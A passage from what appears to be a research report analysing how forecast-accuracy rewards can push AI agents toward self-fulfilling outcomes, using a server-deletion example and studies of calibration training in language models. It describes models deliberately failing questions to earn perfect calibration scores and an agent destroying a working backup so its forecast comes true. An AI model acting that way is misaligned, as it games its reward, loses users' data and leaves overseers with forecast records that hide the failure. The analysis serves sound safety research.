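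w + λ ln(p/(1 − p))

As p approaches 0, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the slope is negative there however large w is. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reversible, the average penalty is about 0.0079λ, so w would have to be 7.9λ to offset it. If the chance is one in a million, w would have to be 14.8λ. Under the Brier score, w = λ is enough in both cases.

How much this matters depends on the ratio of w to λ. The reward stops falling at p = 1/(1 + e^(w/λ)), which is 0.27 when w equals λ and 0.007 when w is five times λ. In the second case it falls by less than 0.01λ in total. A developer can also cap the forecasts. If the agent may only state probabilities between 1% and 99%, a w of 4.6λ is enough to stop the reward from falling at any p. The choice of λ needs more care, though, because the logarithmic penalty for moving the folder on the server is 0.67, so the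 agent switches to permanent deletion at a λ of 0.15 instead of 0.42.

### Which kind of certainty is cheaper

If w is zero, the agent chooses whichever certain outcome hurts its task performance less. For an ordinary server, that will usually be the one that is certain to be irreversible. This is an inference from how restores work, not from measurements.

A restore succeeds only if the copy is complete, the store is readable, somebody has the password and the job finishes within the time limit. If there are five such conditions and each is met 95% of the time, the restore works 77% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires meeting each condition about 99.8% of the time, but making any one of them fail every time lowers it to zero. At PocketOS, a single call deleted the database and its backups. If the label only records the agent's own restores, the agent can ensure that no success is recorded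 by doing nothing.

In many cases, a destructive action is not the easiest way to get a predictable result. If several people hold independent copies of a file and each copy survives with probability 0.9, three copies give a 99.9% chance that at least one is left. An agent that wanted to be sure none was left would have to destroy all three. Some storage services refuse all requests to erase data for a fixed period. Most desktop computers move deleted files to a recycle area, and erasing them permanently takes an extra step. Many useful actions, such as reading a file, take no effort to reverse.

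These cases suggest that the design of the storage can matter as much as the reward. Suppose a retention lock requires the agent to file a request before permanently deleting anything, which cuts the task value of deletion from 0.70 to 0.50. With λ = 1 and no direct reversibility reward, moving is worth 0.56, deleting 0.50 and copying 0.60. The agent now copies the folder first, even though the forecast reward that led it to destroy the folder before hasn't changed.

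### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained reinforcement learning agents whose only reward was the predictability of what they saw. During each run, the program fits a probability model to the states the agent has visited so far. At every step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the new state. This reward is a logarithmic forecast score. Because the forecast is based on the agent's own history, the agent can raise its score by staying in familiar situations.

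It worked surprisingly well. In Tetris, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In scenes from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents that sought novelty did worse at all of these tasks. The humanoids jumped off, and the Tetris agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks.

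Berseth and colleagues also added the surprise term to an ordinary task reward, with a weight that corresponds to λ. The added term sped up learning a little in the easier games and substantially in the harder tasks, including learning to walk, where it also reduced falls or deaths. They had expected these gains in tasks where the reward already favours avoiding unpredictable events such as falling.

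That condition separates these worlds from the server. In Tetris, new blocks keep arriving, so the agent needs skill to keep the board predictable, and doing so also means playing well. A folder on a disk stays the same until someone changes it. Berseth and colleagues say their method may settle on trivial behaviour in such static worlds, and for that reason they expected it to do poorly on most Atari games. Their results are good evidence that a reward for predictability can strongly shape behaviour, but whether that behaviour is useful depends on which states are predictable.

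*Deconstructing deep active inference*, by Champion, Grześ and colleagues, compares two versions of an agent on a simple image-based task. One version maximised the task reward and solved the task. The other also had a term that favoured a close match between its predictions and what it then inferred from the image. It chose "down" almost every time, became very good at predicting what that action did, and failed the task. The task reward determined which action it settled on, because the average reward was zero for "down" and negative for every other action. This failure is not inevitable, since another agent from the same school of research solves the task, although Champion and colleagues question the derivation behind that agent.

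The choice formula assumes that the agent already knows p. An agent that is still learning also loses λ(q − p)² for forecast errors, so it has a reason to avoid actions it has not practised. Suppose the agent on the server has never copied a folder and forecasts a 0.5 chance that copying is reversible, when the true chance is 1. Its average penalty is 0.25, the same as if the outcome were a coin toss. At λ = 1, copying scores 0.35 and deletion scores 0.70, so the agent keeps deleting and never gets the practice that would correct its forecast.

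### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of the brain, has faced a similar objection for years. The principle holds that organisms perceive and act to keep surprise low, where surprise is the improbability of what they sense. Critics argued that such an organism should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debated this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

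Friston answers that surprise is always relative to a model. A dark room has low entropy in itself, H(s), but an organism minimises H(s | m), its average surprise given the model m that evolution and experience have built into it. An animal that expects food, light and company finds the dark room very surprising and leaves, while creatures that evolved in caves don't find it surprising and stay.

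Thornton still objected that if the model can be anything, the theory fits any behaviour and is nearly true by definition. He imagined four camera robots at a football ground, all minimising surprise but each calculating probabilities in its own way. One wanders off and ends up in a back room, looking at a tartan flag.

Friston's answer does little for the agent on the server, because an honest forecaster changes its forecast to fit the action it is about to take. It has no fixed expectation that would make a permanent deletion surprising. Suppose we gave the agent one, a 0.95 probability that the folder can be restored, and scored that number with the Brier score whatever the agent did. The penalty would be 0.0025 if the folder can be restored and 0.9025 if not, a difference of 0.9. The agent would then have the same incentive as under a direct reversibility reward of w = 0.9λ, and would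 no longer be drawn towards certainty in either direction. But the 0.95 would no longer be a forecast, because the agent would report it before every action.

Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the dark room objection to the theory, noting that people ride rollercoasters and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake. In a reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark pointed to deep-set predictions about the state of the body, some innate and held with great confidence. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe this as a bias towards predicting good outcomes, such as a full stomach, and then acting to make them true. In this report's terms, that bias is equivalent to a direct reward. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, also considers the dark room a serious problem, and argues that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence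 or require calculations that no brain could carry out.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) offer a different solution in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that wants few prediction errors in the long run should explore, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. This argument does apply to the server. Suppose a test restore would show whether the untested store works. With no forecast reward and no direct reversibility reward, the agent gains nothing from the test, because it will move the folder whatever the result. With λ = 1, it will run the test if doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.10, because it can then move the folder, keep the full task value of 0.80 and make a forecast that is certain to be right.

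With w = 0, the agent moves the folder even when the test shows that the store is broken, and correctly forecasts a 0. With w = 0.3, it copies the folder first.

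## What happens when language models are rewarded for forecasting their own success

Developers can train a language model to answer a question and state the chance that its answer is right. Here the answer is the action and its correctness is the label, so y is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if not. The model partly controls this label. It cannot make a hard question easier, but it can write "Unknown" and state a confidence of 0, which is sure to be accurate. On the server, the equivalent would be to wipe every copy of the folder and forecast 0.

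Ordinary training gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and a wrong answer costs no more than admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a forecast score to this reward. Their model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

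y − (q − y)²

The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It sets both λ and w to 1 in the total reward from the first section. There is no separate task reward, because getting the answer right is the whole task. At full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. At a confidence of 0, both earn 0.

### Why the best answer stays best

Damani and colleagues proved that, under this reward, a model does best to state the true chance p that its answer is right, whatever the answer, as under any proper scoring rule. They also proved that a model with honest forecasts does best to give the answer most likely to be right, even though a deliberately wrong answer gets a perfect forecast score. The second result applies the safe weight from the previous section, w = λ, to answers. An honest forecaster's average reward is p², so it averages 0.36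 for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right and 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

The proof covers any proper scoring rule that limits how much worse a correct answer can score than a wrong one given with the same low confidence. A large enough reward for correctness can then outweigh the difference. The logarithmic score has no such limit, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough in every case.

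Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic score with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic score, it soon gave that answer almost every time, with zero accuracy and perfect calibration. Under the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. But the logarithmic score did little harm on ordinary factual questions, where accuracy was 59.5% instead of 62.1%. A reward can therefore favour deliberate failure without training leading the model to it.

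### Results on factual questions

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so that some questions were much harder than others. They compared RLCR with training for correctness alone, and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that reads a finished answer and estimates the chance that it is right.

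| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average Brier penalty | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence, with larger groups given more weight. Training for correctness alone produced an error of 0.37, which is what a model would have if it were right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain.

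RLCR removed almost all of this error. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, which on 1,000 test questions could easily be chance. But every test question came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, so the result is weak evidence of how the model treats questions it has almost no chance of answering, where the incentive to give up is strongest.

Some of the improvement in calibration is also easy to get. A model that is right 62.1% of the time could state 0.621 for every answer, which would give it a calibration error of zero and a Brier penalty of 0.235. RLCR's penalty of 0.21 is only slightly better. Given one right and one wrong answer, RLCR gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

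The classifier is an important comparison because its forecasts cannot affect the answers. On HotpotQA it did almost as well as RLCR. On maths problems it had the same calibration error, 0.10, and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (78% against 67%). RLCR's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar datasets, where its average Brier penalty was 0.21 and the classifier's was 0.27. RLCR also needs only one large model instead of two. A developer worried about forecasts steering actions would lose fairly little by using the classifier instead.

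### Rewarding the score alone

Damani and colleagues also continued training the model they had trained for correctness, using the Brier score alone, which sets w to zero. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier penalty and calibration error were also zero. When they applied the same score only to the analysis and the confidence, so that it could not change the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

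Tan, Lin and colleagues found the same collapse with smaller models (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026). When they rewarded two Qwen models using only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score, accuracy fell to 1% or less on every dataset they reported. They use the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model answering wrongly to make its forecast accurate, and they worked out which rewards encourage it.

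They write the reward as two functions, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, and set three conditions:

- More confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one.
- An honest forecast must earn the most on average.
- The average reward of an honest forecaster must rise with the chance that its answer is right.

Their theorem turns these conditions into a simple check. For honest forecasts to be best, the slopes of the two functions must satisfy

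f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q

and this shared ratio must never be positive. It is then enough to look at the lowest confidence, where a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one, or f(0) ≥ g(0). This works because an honest forecaster's average reward, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), has the slope f(p) − g(p). That gap only grows as confidence rises, so if it isn't negative at 0 it isn't negative anywhere. (A gap of zero throughout would leave the model indifferent, so the strict version of the theorem also requires the shared ratio to be negative.)

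If the Brier score has a weight of k, the reward at zero confidence is 1 − k for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so k can be at most 1. Some rewards with an unlimited penalty also pass the check. For example, a reward can give q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1, but at zero confidence right and wrong answers both get 0. Damani and colleagues considered only a fixed reward for correctness, so their theorem does not cover this case.

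### What happens when the score counts for too much

Tan and colleagues tried these rewards on three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain maths problems, and the other two are HotpotQA and a modified version of it. In the modified version, easy questions come with both of the sources they need, medium questions with one and hard questions with neither. Only Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters, went through training on all four. Its accuracy was as follows:

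| Dataset | Correctness only | Plus Brier score, weight 1 | Plus Brier score, weight 2 | Plus logarithmic score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| DeepMath-103K | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 9.5% |

Giving the Brier score a weight of 1 did little harm to performance on any of the four datasets. Doubling the weight made no difference on two of them, destroyed performance on a third and reduced it somewhat on the fourth.

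In theory, a model rewarded with a Brier weight of 2 should deliberately fail any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. An honest attempt earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5, while a deliberate failure with a confidence of 0 earns nothing. In general, the break-even point under the Brier score is 1 − w/λ, which gives 0.7 in the server example, where w = 0.3 and λ = 1. For the logarithmic score with a weight of 1, it is about 0.65, so that reward should lead the model to give up on more questions than a Brier weight of 2 would.

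Accuracy losses on HotpotQA-Modified followed this pattern. With the Brier weight at 2, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard questions and from 42.5% to 23.2% on medium ones, but only from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy ones. Accuracy fell much further at all three levels with the logarithmic score. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On BigMath, the model got only 32.3% of the hard problems right, so it should have given up on many of them, but doubling the Brier weight lowered its accuracy only to 31.9%. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when models give up. One possible explanation is that a model that can't yet tell which questions it is likely to get right has to treat the whole dataset alike. It then earns more reward by giving up on everything if its average accuracy is below the break-even point, and by trying everything if it is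 above. The model's accuracy is below both break-even points on DeepMath-103K and just above them on BigMath and HotpotQA. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model can see when a source is missing and give up selectively.

This explanation works best for early training. By the end of training, the BigMath model could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well but still attempted the hard problems. Perhaps it had never produced enough deliberate failures for training to reinforce them.

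A smaller weight on the logarithmic score also avoided the damage. The models stated whole-number confidences from 0 to 100, which the software converted to probabilities from about 0.5% to 99.5%. With probabilities limited to this range and a weight of 0.19, a model can almost never get a higher reward by failing deliberately. Accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was 41.9% at this weight.

### Giving up can be reasonable

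A model that answers "Unknown" may be doing what its user wants, especially when both of the sources it needs are missing. Tan and colleagues used another language model to judge how often the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 declined to answer. On the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen declined 27% of the time before training and 6% after training for correctness alone. It declined 25% of the time after training with the Brier score at the safe weight of 1, 53% at a weight of 2, and 66% with the logarithmic score.

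At the safe weight, accuracy on these questions was 18.9%, slightly lower than the 21.3% from correctness-only training. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that an honest attempt never earns less than a deliberate failure. An attempt with a 0.1 chance of success earns an average of only 0.01, so the difference may be too small to affect training.

Lower accuracy doesn't always mean that a model is gaming its reward. The reward with the unlimited penalty passes Tan and colleagues' check, but it lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy on DeepMath-103K to 26.4%. One of Damani and colleagues' maths-trained models had an accuracy of only 43.8% on unfamiliar questions. They read its output and found that it often reasoned its way to the right answer, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line of instructions raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

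Some rewards that pass the check penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 18 percentage points under the reward that penalized overconfidence least, by 2 points under the Brier score and by less than 1 point under the reward with the unlimited penalty. For the server, a developer might prefer a reward that penalizes overconfidence more, because an unnecessary backup costs $250 and a lost folder costs $2,000.

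### Agents that search before they answer

The models so far answered without using any tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that can search for information or run code before answering. The two tools had opposite effects on a 3-billion-parameter model's confidence in its wrong answers. On NQ, a set of factual questions, that confidence averaged 0.88 without search and 0.95 after training with search. On a set of maths problems, it averaged 0.97 without code and 0.89 after training with code. Each comparison used only questions the model got wrong in every condition.

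Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that a search nearly always returns something, helpful or not, while faulty code often produces an error message. An agent on the server could run into the same problem. Reading a page that says the company makes nightly backups may, like a search, make the agent more confident without telling it much. A test restore is more like running code because it can visibly fail.

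They then trained search agents with RLCR's reward and two alternatives. The results on NQ, with accuracy first and calibration error second, were:

| Model | Correctness only | Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | Brier weight 1/3 | Separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1%, 0.53 | 22.3%, 0.09 | 44.5%, 0.31 | 45.5%, 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1%, 0.36 | 65.2%, 0.22 | 67.7%, 0.28 | 69.3%, 0.24 |
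| Qwen3-4B | 45.7%, 0.45 | 28.5%, 0.12 | 44.2%, 0.27 | 45.5%, 0.27 |

RLCR's weight had been harmless in Damani and colleagues' experiments, but here it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on a set of less familiar questions from 40.7% to 24.4%. That model, which has 7 billion parameters, did improve on NQ. Its calibration error on the less familiar questions was only 0.05, so someone who checked only calibration would have judged the training a success.

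Xuan and colleagues blame a tie in the reward. With a Brier weight of 1, a wrong answer honestly given a confidence of 0 earns 0, the same as a right answer given a confidence of 0. Their separated reward pays 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence and β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. Every right answer therefore earns at least 1, and every wrong one earns at most 0.

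If β₁ and β₂ are both equal to some β, this reward can be rewritten as

(1 + β)y − β(q − y)²

which is the Brier reward with more weight on correctness, w = 1 + β and λ = β. The lower Brier weight of 1/3 does much the same thing, so it is not surprising that both restored accuracy. If the two constants differ, an honest forecast is no longer best. For example, with β₁ twice β₂, a model with an even chance of being right does best to state 0.67.

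The tie alone can't fully explain the damage, because an attempt with honest confidence still earns p², while deliberate failure earns 0. But these agents started out overconfident. Suppose an agent is right 43% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95. At a Brier weight of 1, it loses about 0.09 per question on average, so it would do better by failing deliberately and stating a confidence of 0. It would do better still, earning 0.18, if it kept its answers and lowered its confidence to 0.43. Training can push it towards either. At a weight of 1/3, the overconfident agent already earns about 0.26 per question, so deliberate failure would lower its reward.

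This is an inference from the reward formula, and it isn't enough to predict how training will turn out. The untrained model in Damani and colleagues' experiment was also badly overconfident, yet RLCR raised its accuracy. The studies used different models, tools and training set-ups, so comparing them cannot show why their results differed.

The separated reward kept the agents accurate, but their forecasts were still poor. For the smallest model on NQ, the average Brier penalty was 0.303. A constant forecast of 0.455, the model's average accuracy, would have had a penalty of 0.248.

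### From answers to deletions

The experiments support the basic argument of the previous section. When the forecast score counts for too much, models can learn to choose outcomes that are easy to predict, even if those outcomes are bad. But no model in the three studies had to forecast whether an action could be undone, and several differences between the experiments and the server case limit how far the results apply to it.

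A model facing a hard question can be certain of the outcome only by failing. An agent on the server can also copy the folder first, which makes it certain that the deletion is reversible. The collapse to zero accuracy therefore shows how strongly a model can favor certainty, but not which kind of certainty an agent would choose when both are available.

A question-answering model also gains less from failing than an agent does, because it loses the whole reward for correctness if it writes "Unknown". An agent that permanently deletes a folder still frees the disk and collects the task reward of 0.70. A developer who sets w to zero because reversibility isn't the purpose of the task recreates the score-only condition, except that the agent still has a task to do. The task might keep the agent's behaviour useful, or it might make the irreversible option even more attractive.

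Questions are much easier to label than test restores. Damani and colleagues' software could grade 32 attempts at each question against a fixed key, but a real test restore can take hours and an engineer's time. With fewer labels, an agent's forecasts would probably stay inaccurate for longer, and overconfidence may be what made RLCR's weight harmful for the search agents. All the models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues suspect that gaming depends on both the data and the model's size, so a larger agent might behave differently under the same reward weights.

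The order of events also differs. In Damani and colleagues' set-up, the model answers first and states its confidence afterwards, and the stated confidence doesn't affect the answer key. The agent on the server states its forecast before it deletes anything, and can still change how it carries out the deletion.

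## How a forecast changes what the agent does next

Once the agent on the server has stated its forecast q, the forecast is fixed, but the agent can often still change the label. If the developer rewards accurate forecasts, q affects which label earns the agent more reward.

Under the Brier score with weight λ, the agent loses λ(1 − q)² if the label is 1 and λq² if it is 0. A label of 1 is therefore worth this much more to it than a label of 0:

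λq² − λ(1 − q)² = λ(2q − 1)

After a forecast of 0.5, the agent's score is the same whether or not the folder comes back. After a forecast of 0.9, it scores 0.8λ higher if the folder comes back than if it stays lost, and after a forecast of 0.1 it scores 0.8λ higher if the folder stays lost. A direct reversibility reward, w, adds to this, so the total value of a label of 1 is w + λ(2q − 1), where q is the forecast.

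The danger is clearest when the agent learns something after it has made its forecast. Suppose w is 0, λ is 1, and the agent states 0.1 because it believes the backup store is empty. It then finds that the store holds a copy, and that an engineer who tries to restore the folder the next morning has a 0.6 chance of success. If the agent does nothing, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. If it clears the store, the penalty is only 0.01, so its mistaken forecast has given it a reason to destroy a working backup.

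An honest forecast can also become inaccurate. If the agent states 0.6 and then finds an effortless way to make sure the restore works, the agent will use it, because a penalty of 0.16 is better than an average penalty of 0.24. The folder then comes back every time, and a developer who checked the agent's calibration would probably conclude that its forecasts of 0.6 were underconfident.

Other strictly proper scoring rules have the same effect, because an honest forecaster's average score under any of them is a strictly convex function G of the forecast q. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the standard formula for recovering the score from G. For a yes-or-no label, a label of 1 scores G′(q) more than a label of 0. This slope rises with q, so a higher forecast always makes a label of 1 more valuable relative to a label of 0. The slope is 2q − 1 for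 the Brier score. For the logarithmic score it is ln(q/(1 − q)), which has no upper or lower limit.

### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose the agent can always restore the folder if it tries, and nobody else will try. Restoring earns the direct reward of w = 1 but costs the agent 0.6 in time that it could spend on other rewarded work. With no forecast reward, it gains 0.4 by restoring, so it always does. Now the developer adds a forecast reward with λ = 0.8:

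| Forecast q | Payoff if it restores | Payoff if it does not | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0 | Leaves the folder lost |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.20 | Restores |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.80 | Restores |

Forecasts of 0 and 1 both come true. Either gives the agent a perfect Brier score and perfect calibration, so a developer could not tell from the forecast record alone that one of these agents is failing to restore lost folders that it could restore.

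An agent that plans its forecast and its conduct together compares 0 with 0.4, states 1 and restores the folder. But an agent may instead improve one thing at a time, as it might if training adjusts the forecast to fit past conduct and then adjusts the conduct to fit the forecast. If this agent starts from a forecast of 0, restoring would lower its payoff to −0.4, so it leaves the folder lost. Given that conduct, 0 is the best forecast. Neither change helps without the other, and the agent stays where it is. (Retraining on an agent's own log can cause a similar trap even without a reward for accuracy.)

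Small joint changes do not help either. If the agent restores a fraction x of its deleted folders and always forecasts x, its average payoff is

0.4x − 0.8x(1 − x) = −0.4x + 0.8x²

This falls until the agent restores a quarter of the folders, then rises, reaching zero again when it restores half. A training method that follows small improvements would push an agent that restores one folder in ten towards restoring none.

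This happens even though w is larger than λ, which was the safe condition when the agent chose among actions of known task value. That condition still keeps w + λ(2q − 1) from going below zero, so the agent never gains from destroying a backup. But after a forecast of 0, a label of 1 is worth only w − λ = 0.2, which is less than the 0.6 the agent loses by restoring. To rule out the trap, w has to be at least λ plus that loss, or 1.4 in this example. The developer could also keep w at 1 and lower λ to below 0.4.

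The trap can also make an agent lose more value than a poor choice of action would. With w included, an agent that picked the best combination of action and forecast could lose at most λ/4, or 0.2 here, while the trapped agent loses 0.4. In general, an agent that has already stated a forecast of 0 may pass up a restore with a net value of up to λ.

If the net value of restoring is greater than λ, the agent restores regardless of its forecast, and if restoring is a net loss of more than λ, it never restores. The forecast can change what the agent does only between those limits. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, found something similar in a model of two employees who work on a project and bet on whether it will succeed. When the difference in cost between hard work and slacking is within a certain range, a market based on the quadratic score (another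 name for the Brier score) leaves the employees' effort as it would have been without the market, and their forecasts are honest. When the costs are equal, the employees may slack and misreport. If hard work costs them more than it earns, the market does not make them work harder, and they slack and honestly predict the result.

### The photographer who predicts her own working hours

Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied people who forecast their own actions for pay. In their main example, someone who needs photographs of a particular place asks a photographer when she will take them tomorrow. She declares a probability for each time slot. The next day she sees the weather, picks a slot, and receives a payment that depends on her declaration and on the slot she picked. She wants the highest total of this payment and her gross utility, which is what the work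 is worth to her before the payment:

| | Sunny (70%) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

A declaration is self-fulfilling if it matches how often she will work in each slot and she has no reason to change her plan once she sees the weather. Oka and colleagues proved that her best declaration is always self-fulfilling if the payment is a strictly proper scoring rule. They also proved that under any other payment rule, there is someone whose best declaration is not self-fulfilling.

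The proof of the first result has two steps. If her best declaration did not match her plan, she could earn more by keeping the plan and declaring its true probabilities. If she would want to change her plan in some kind of weather, she could have earned more by making that change from the start and keeping the same declaration. Either way, the declaration would not have been the best one.

For the converse, suppose a payment rule is not strictly proper. Then for some true probabilities, a different declaration pays at least as well. Oka and colleagues imagine a worker for whom each kind of weather makes one slot so valuable that no payment could change when she works. If the weather follows those probabilities, so do her working hours, and she can declare something else without lowering her expected pay.

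The photographer's payment in the example comes from the spherical score, which is strictly proper. If d is the probability she declared for the slot she actually works in, she receives

αd / √(d² + (1 − d)²)

The reward scale α is the most she can earn, and she earns it by declaring one slot for certain and keeping to it. Without any payment she would work in the daytime when it is sunny and at night when it rains, and on a cloudy day she would not care. Her main options compare as follows:

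| Reward scale | Chance of daytime work, as declared and planned | Average gross utility | Average payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 8.8 | 4.12 | 12.92 |
| 5 | 90% | 8.8 | 4.53 | 13.33 |
| 5 | 100% | 8.0 | 5.00 | 13.00 |
| 10 | 90% | 8.8 | 9.06 | 17.86 |
| 10 | 100% | 8.0 | 10.00 | 18.00 |

To work in the daytime 80% of the time, she would have to toss a coin on cloudy days. But once she has declared 80%, daytime work earns her 4.85 and night work only 1.21, so she would work in the daytime without tossing the coin. At a reward scale of 5, her best choice is to anticipate this and declare 90%. She loses nothing by doing so, because the two slots are equally good for her on cloudy days.

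At a reward scale of 10, she declares that she is certain to work in the daytime. If it then rains, daytime work brings her 0 from the work and 10 from the forecast reward, while night work brings her 8 and no reward. She therefore works in the rain, for a gross utility of 0 instead of 8. Since it rains one day in ten, the average loss is 0.8. She switches to this plan at a scale of about 8.5. Oka and colleagues note that the loss can never exceed the reward scale, since nobody gives up more than the reward they stand to gain.

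The theorem covers only the best declaration, and finding it can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of slots and kinds of weather. Oka and colleagues therefore suggest a shortcut. The photographer starts with any declaration, works out her best slot for each kind of weather, declares the resulting probabilities, and repeats until the declaration stops changing. They prove that this always ends in a self-fulfilling declaration, though it may not be the best one. In simulations with four to eight actions and randomly chosen utilities, the shortcut reached more than 92% of the best possible total, usually after about two rounds.

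This is the same step-by-step improvement that trapped the agent on the server, and the good results depend partly on where the simulations started. Each began with the plan that would have been best without any payment. An agent on the server that started that way would restore the folder, forecast 1 and avoid the trap. A bad start can do much more damage. Suppose we raise the photographer's reward scale to 12 and she starts by declaring that she will certainly work at night. Even in the sun, she now gets 12 for working at night and only 10 for working in the daytime, so she keeps to the declaration. Her total is 13.8, compared with 20 if she had started by declaring daytime work.

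### Delay, sabotage and how to pay against them

Nobody else minds which slot the photographer picks. But Shi and colleagues studied forecasters who can take actions that change the outcome, some of which harm the organisation that asked for the forecasts. Their extreme example is a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which might encourage one. According to Di and colleagues, the US Congress stopped a proposal for such markets because of this fear.

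Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, illustrate the remedy with a company that runs an internal market on when its software will be ready. A developer who has bet on a late delivery might delay the work. The company can prevent this by paying each forecaster a subsidy for on-time delivery that exceeds anything they could win by causing a delay. On the server, a w of at least λ has the same effect.

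The subsidy also makes this safeguard cost more with every forecaster, because each person who can delay the software needs a separate one. Without subsidies, the company's cost would not grow with the number of forecasters in the kind of market that Chen and Pennock describe, since each new forecaster pays the previous one's score.

*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) analyzes a version of this problem for task completion times. A worker and a manager both know something about how long a task will take. The manager makes the forecast, and the worker can always work more slowly. If the manager's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual time, the two can collude. The manager forecasts a long time and the worker slows down to match it, which makes the forecast perfect.

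Their solution adds a charge for every day the task takes. For a task of at most ten days, one score of this kind is

2tm − m² − 20t

where m is the forecast and t is the number of days taken. The forecast that earns the most on average is still the expected time, because the charge of 20t does not depend on m. Suppose the forecast is eight days and the worker could finish in five. Under the squared gap, finishing early costs 9 points and waiting until day eight costs nothing. Under the new score, finishing on day five earns −84 and waiting earns −96, so the worker has no reason to wait. Bacon and colleagues proved that if both people receive scores of this type, they do best to share what they know, forecast honestly and work at full speed, and they gain nothing by colluding.

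Neither remedy would be enough to get the trapped agent to restore the folder. Bacon and colleagues assume that the worker loses nothing by working fast, or that pay and promotion already make up for any loss, and their remedy only keeps the forecast score from working against those incentives. In Shi and colleagues' model, forecasters care only about their payments. The agent on the server has to give up 0.6 of other reward to restore the folder, and the developer has to make up for that loss as well.

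There is little evidence of how often people act to make their forecasts come true. Di and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the worry was sound in theory but that nobody had shown it to be justified in practice. Still, it can be easy to do. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), these words were part of an $84,000 betting market on what people would say during the call. Armstrong settled bets that other people had placed, whereas an agent that forecasts its own actions can both make a forecast and act to make it come true.

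### A forecast as a promise

Oka and colleagues wanted forecasts to influence what people do. An electricity supplier or a company running shuttle buses to a big event has to pay for spare capacity if it doesn't know what its customers will do. It can save that money if customers say what they will do and then do it. For such a company, a self-fulfilling forecast works like a promise, and the score makes customers keep it.

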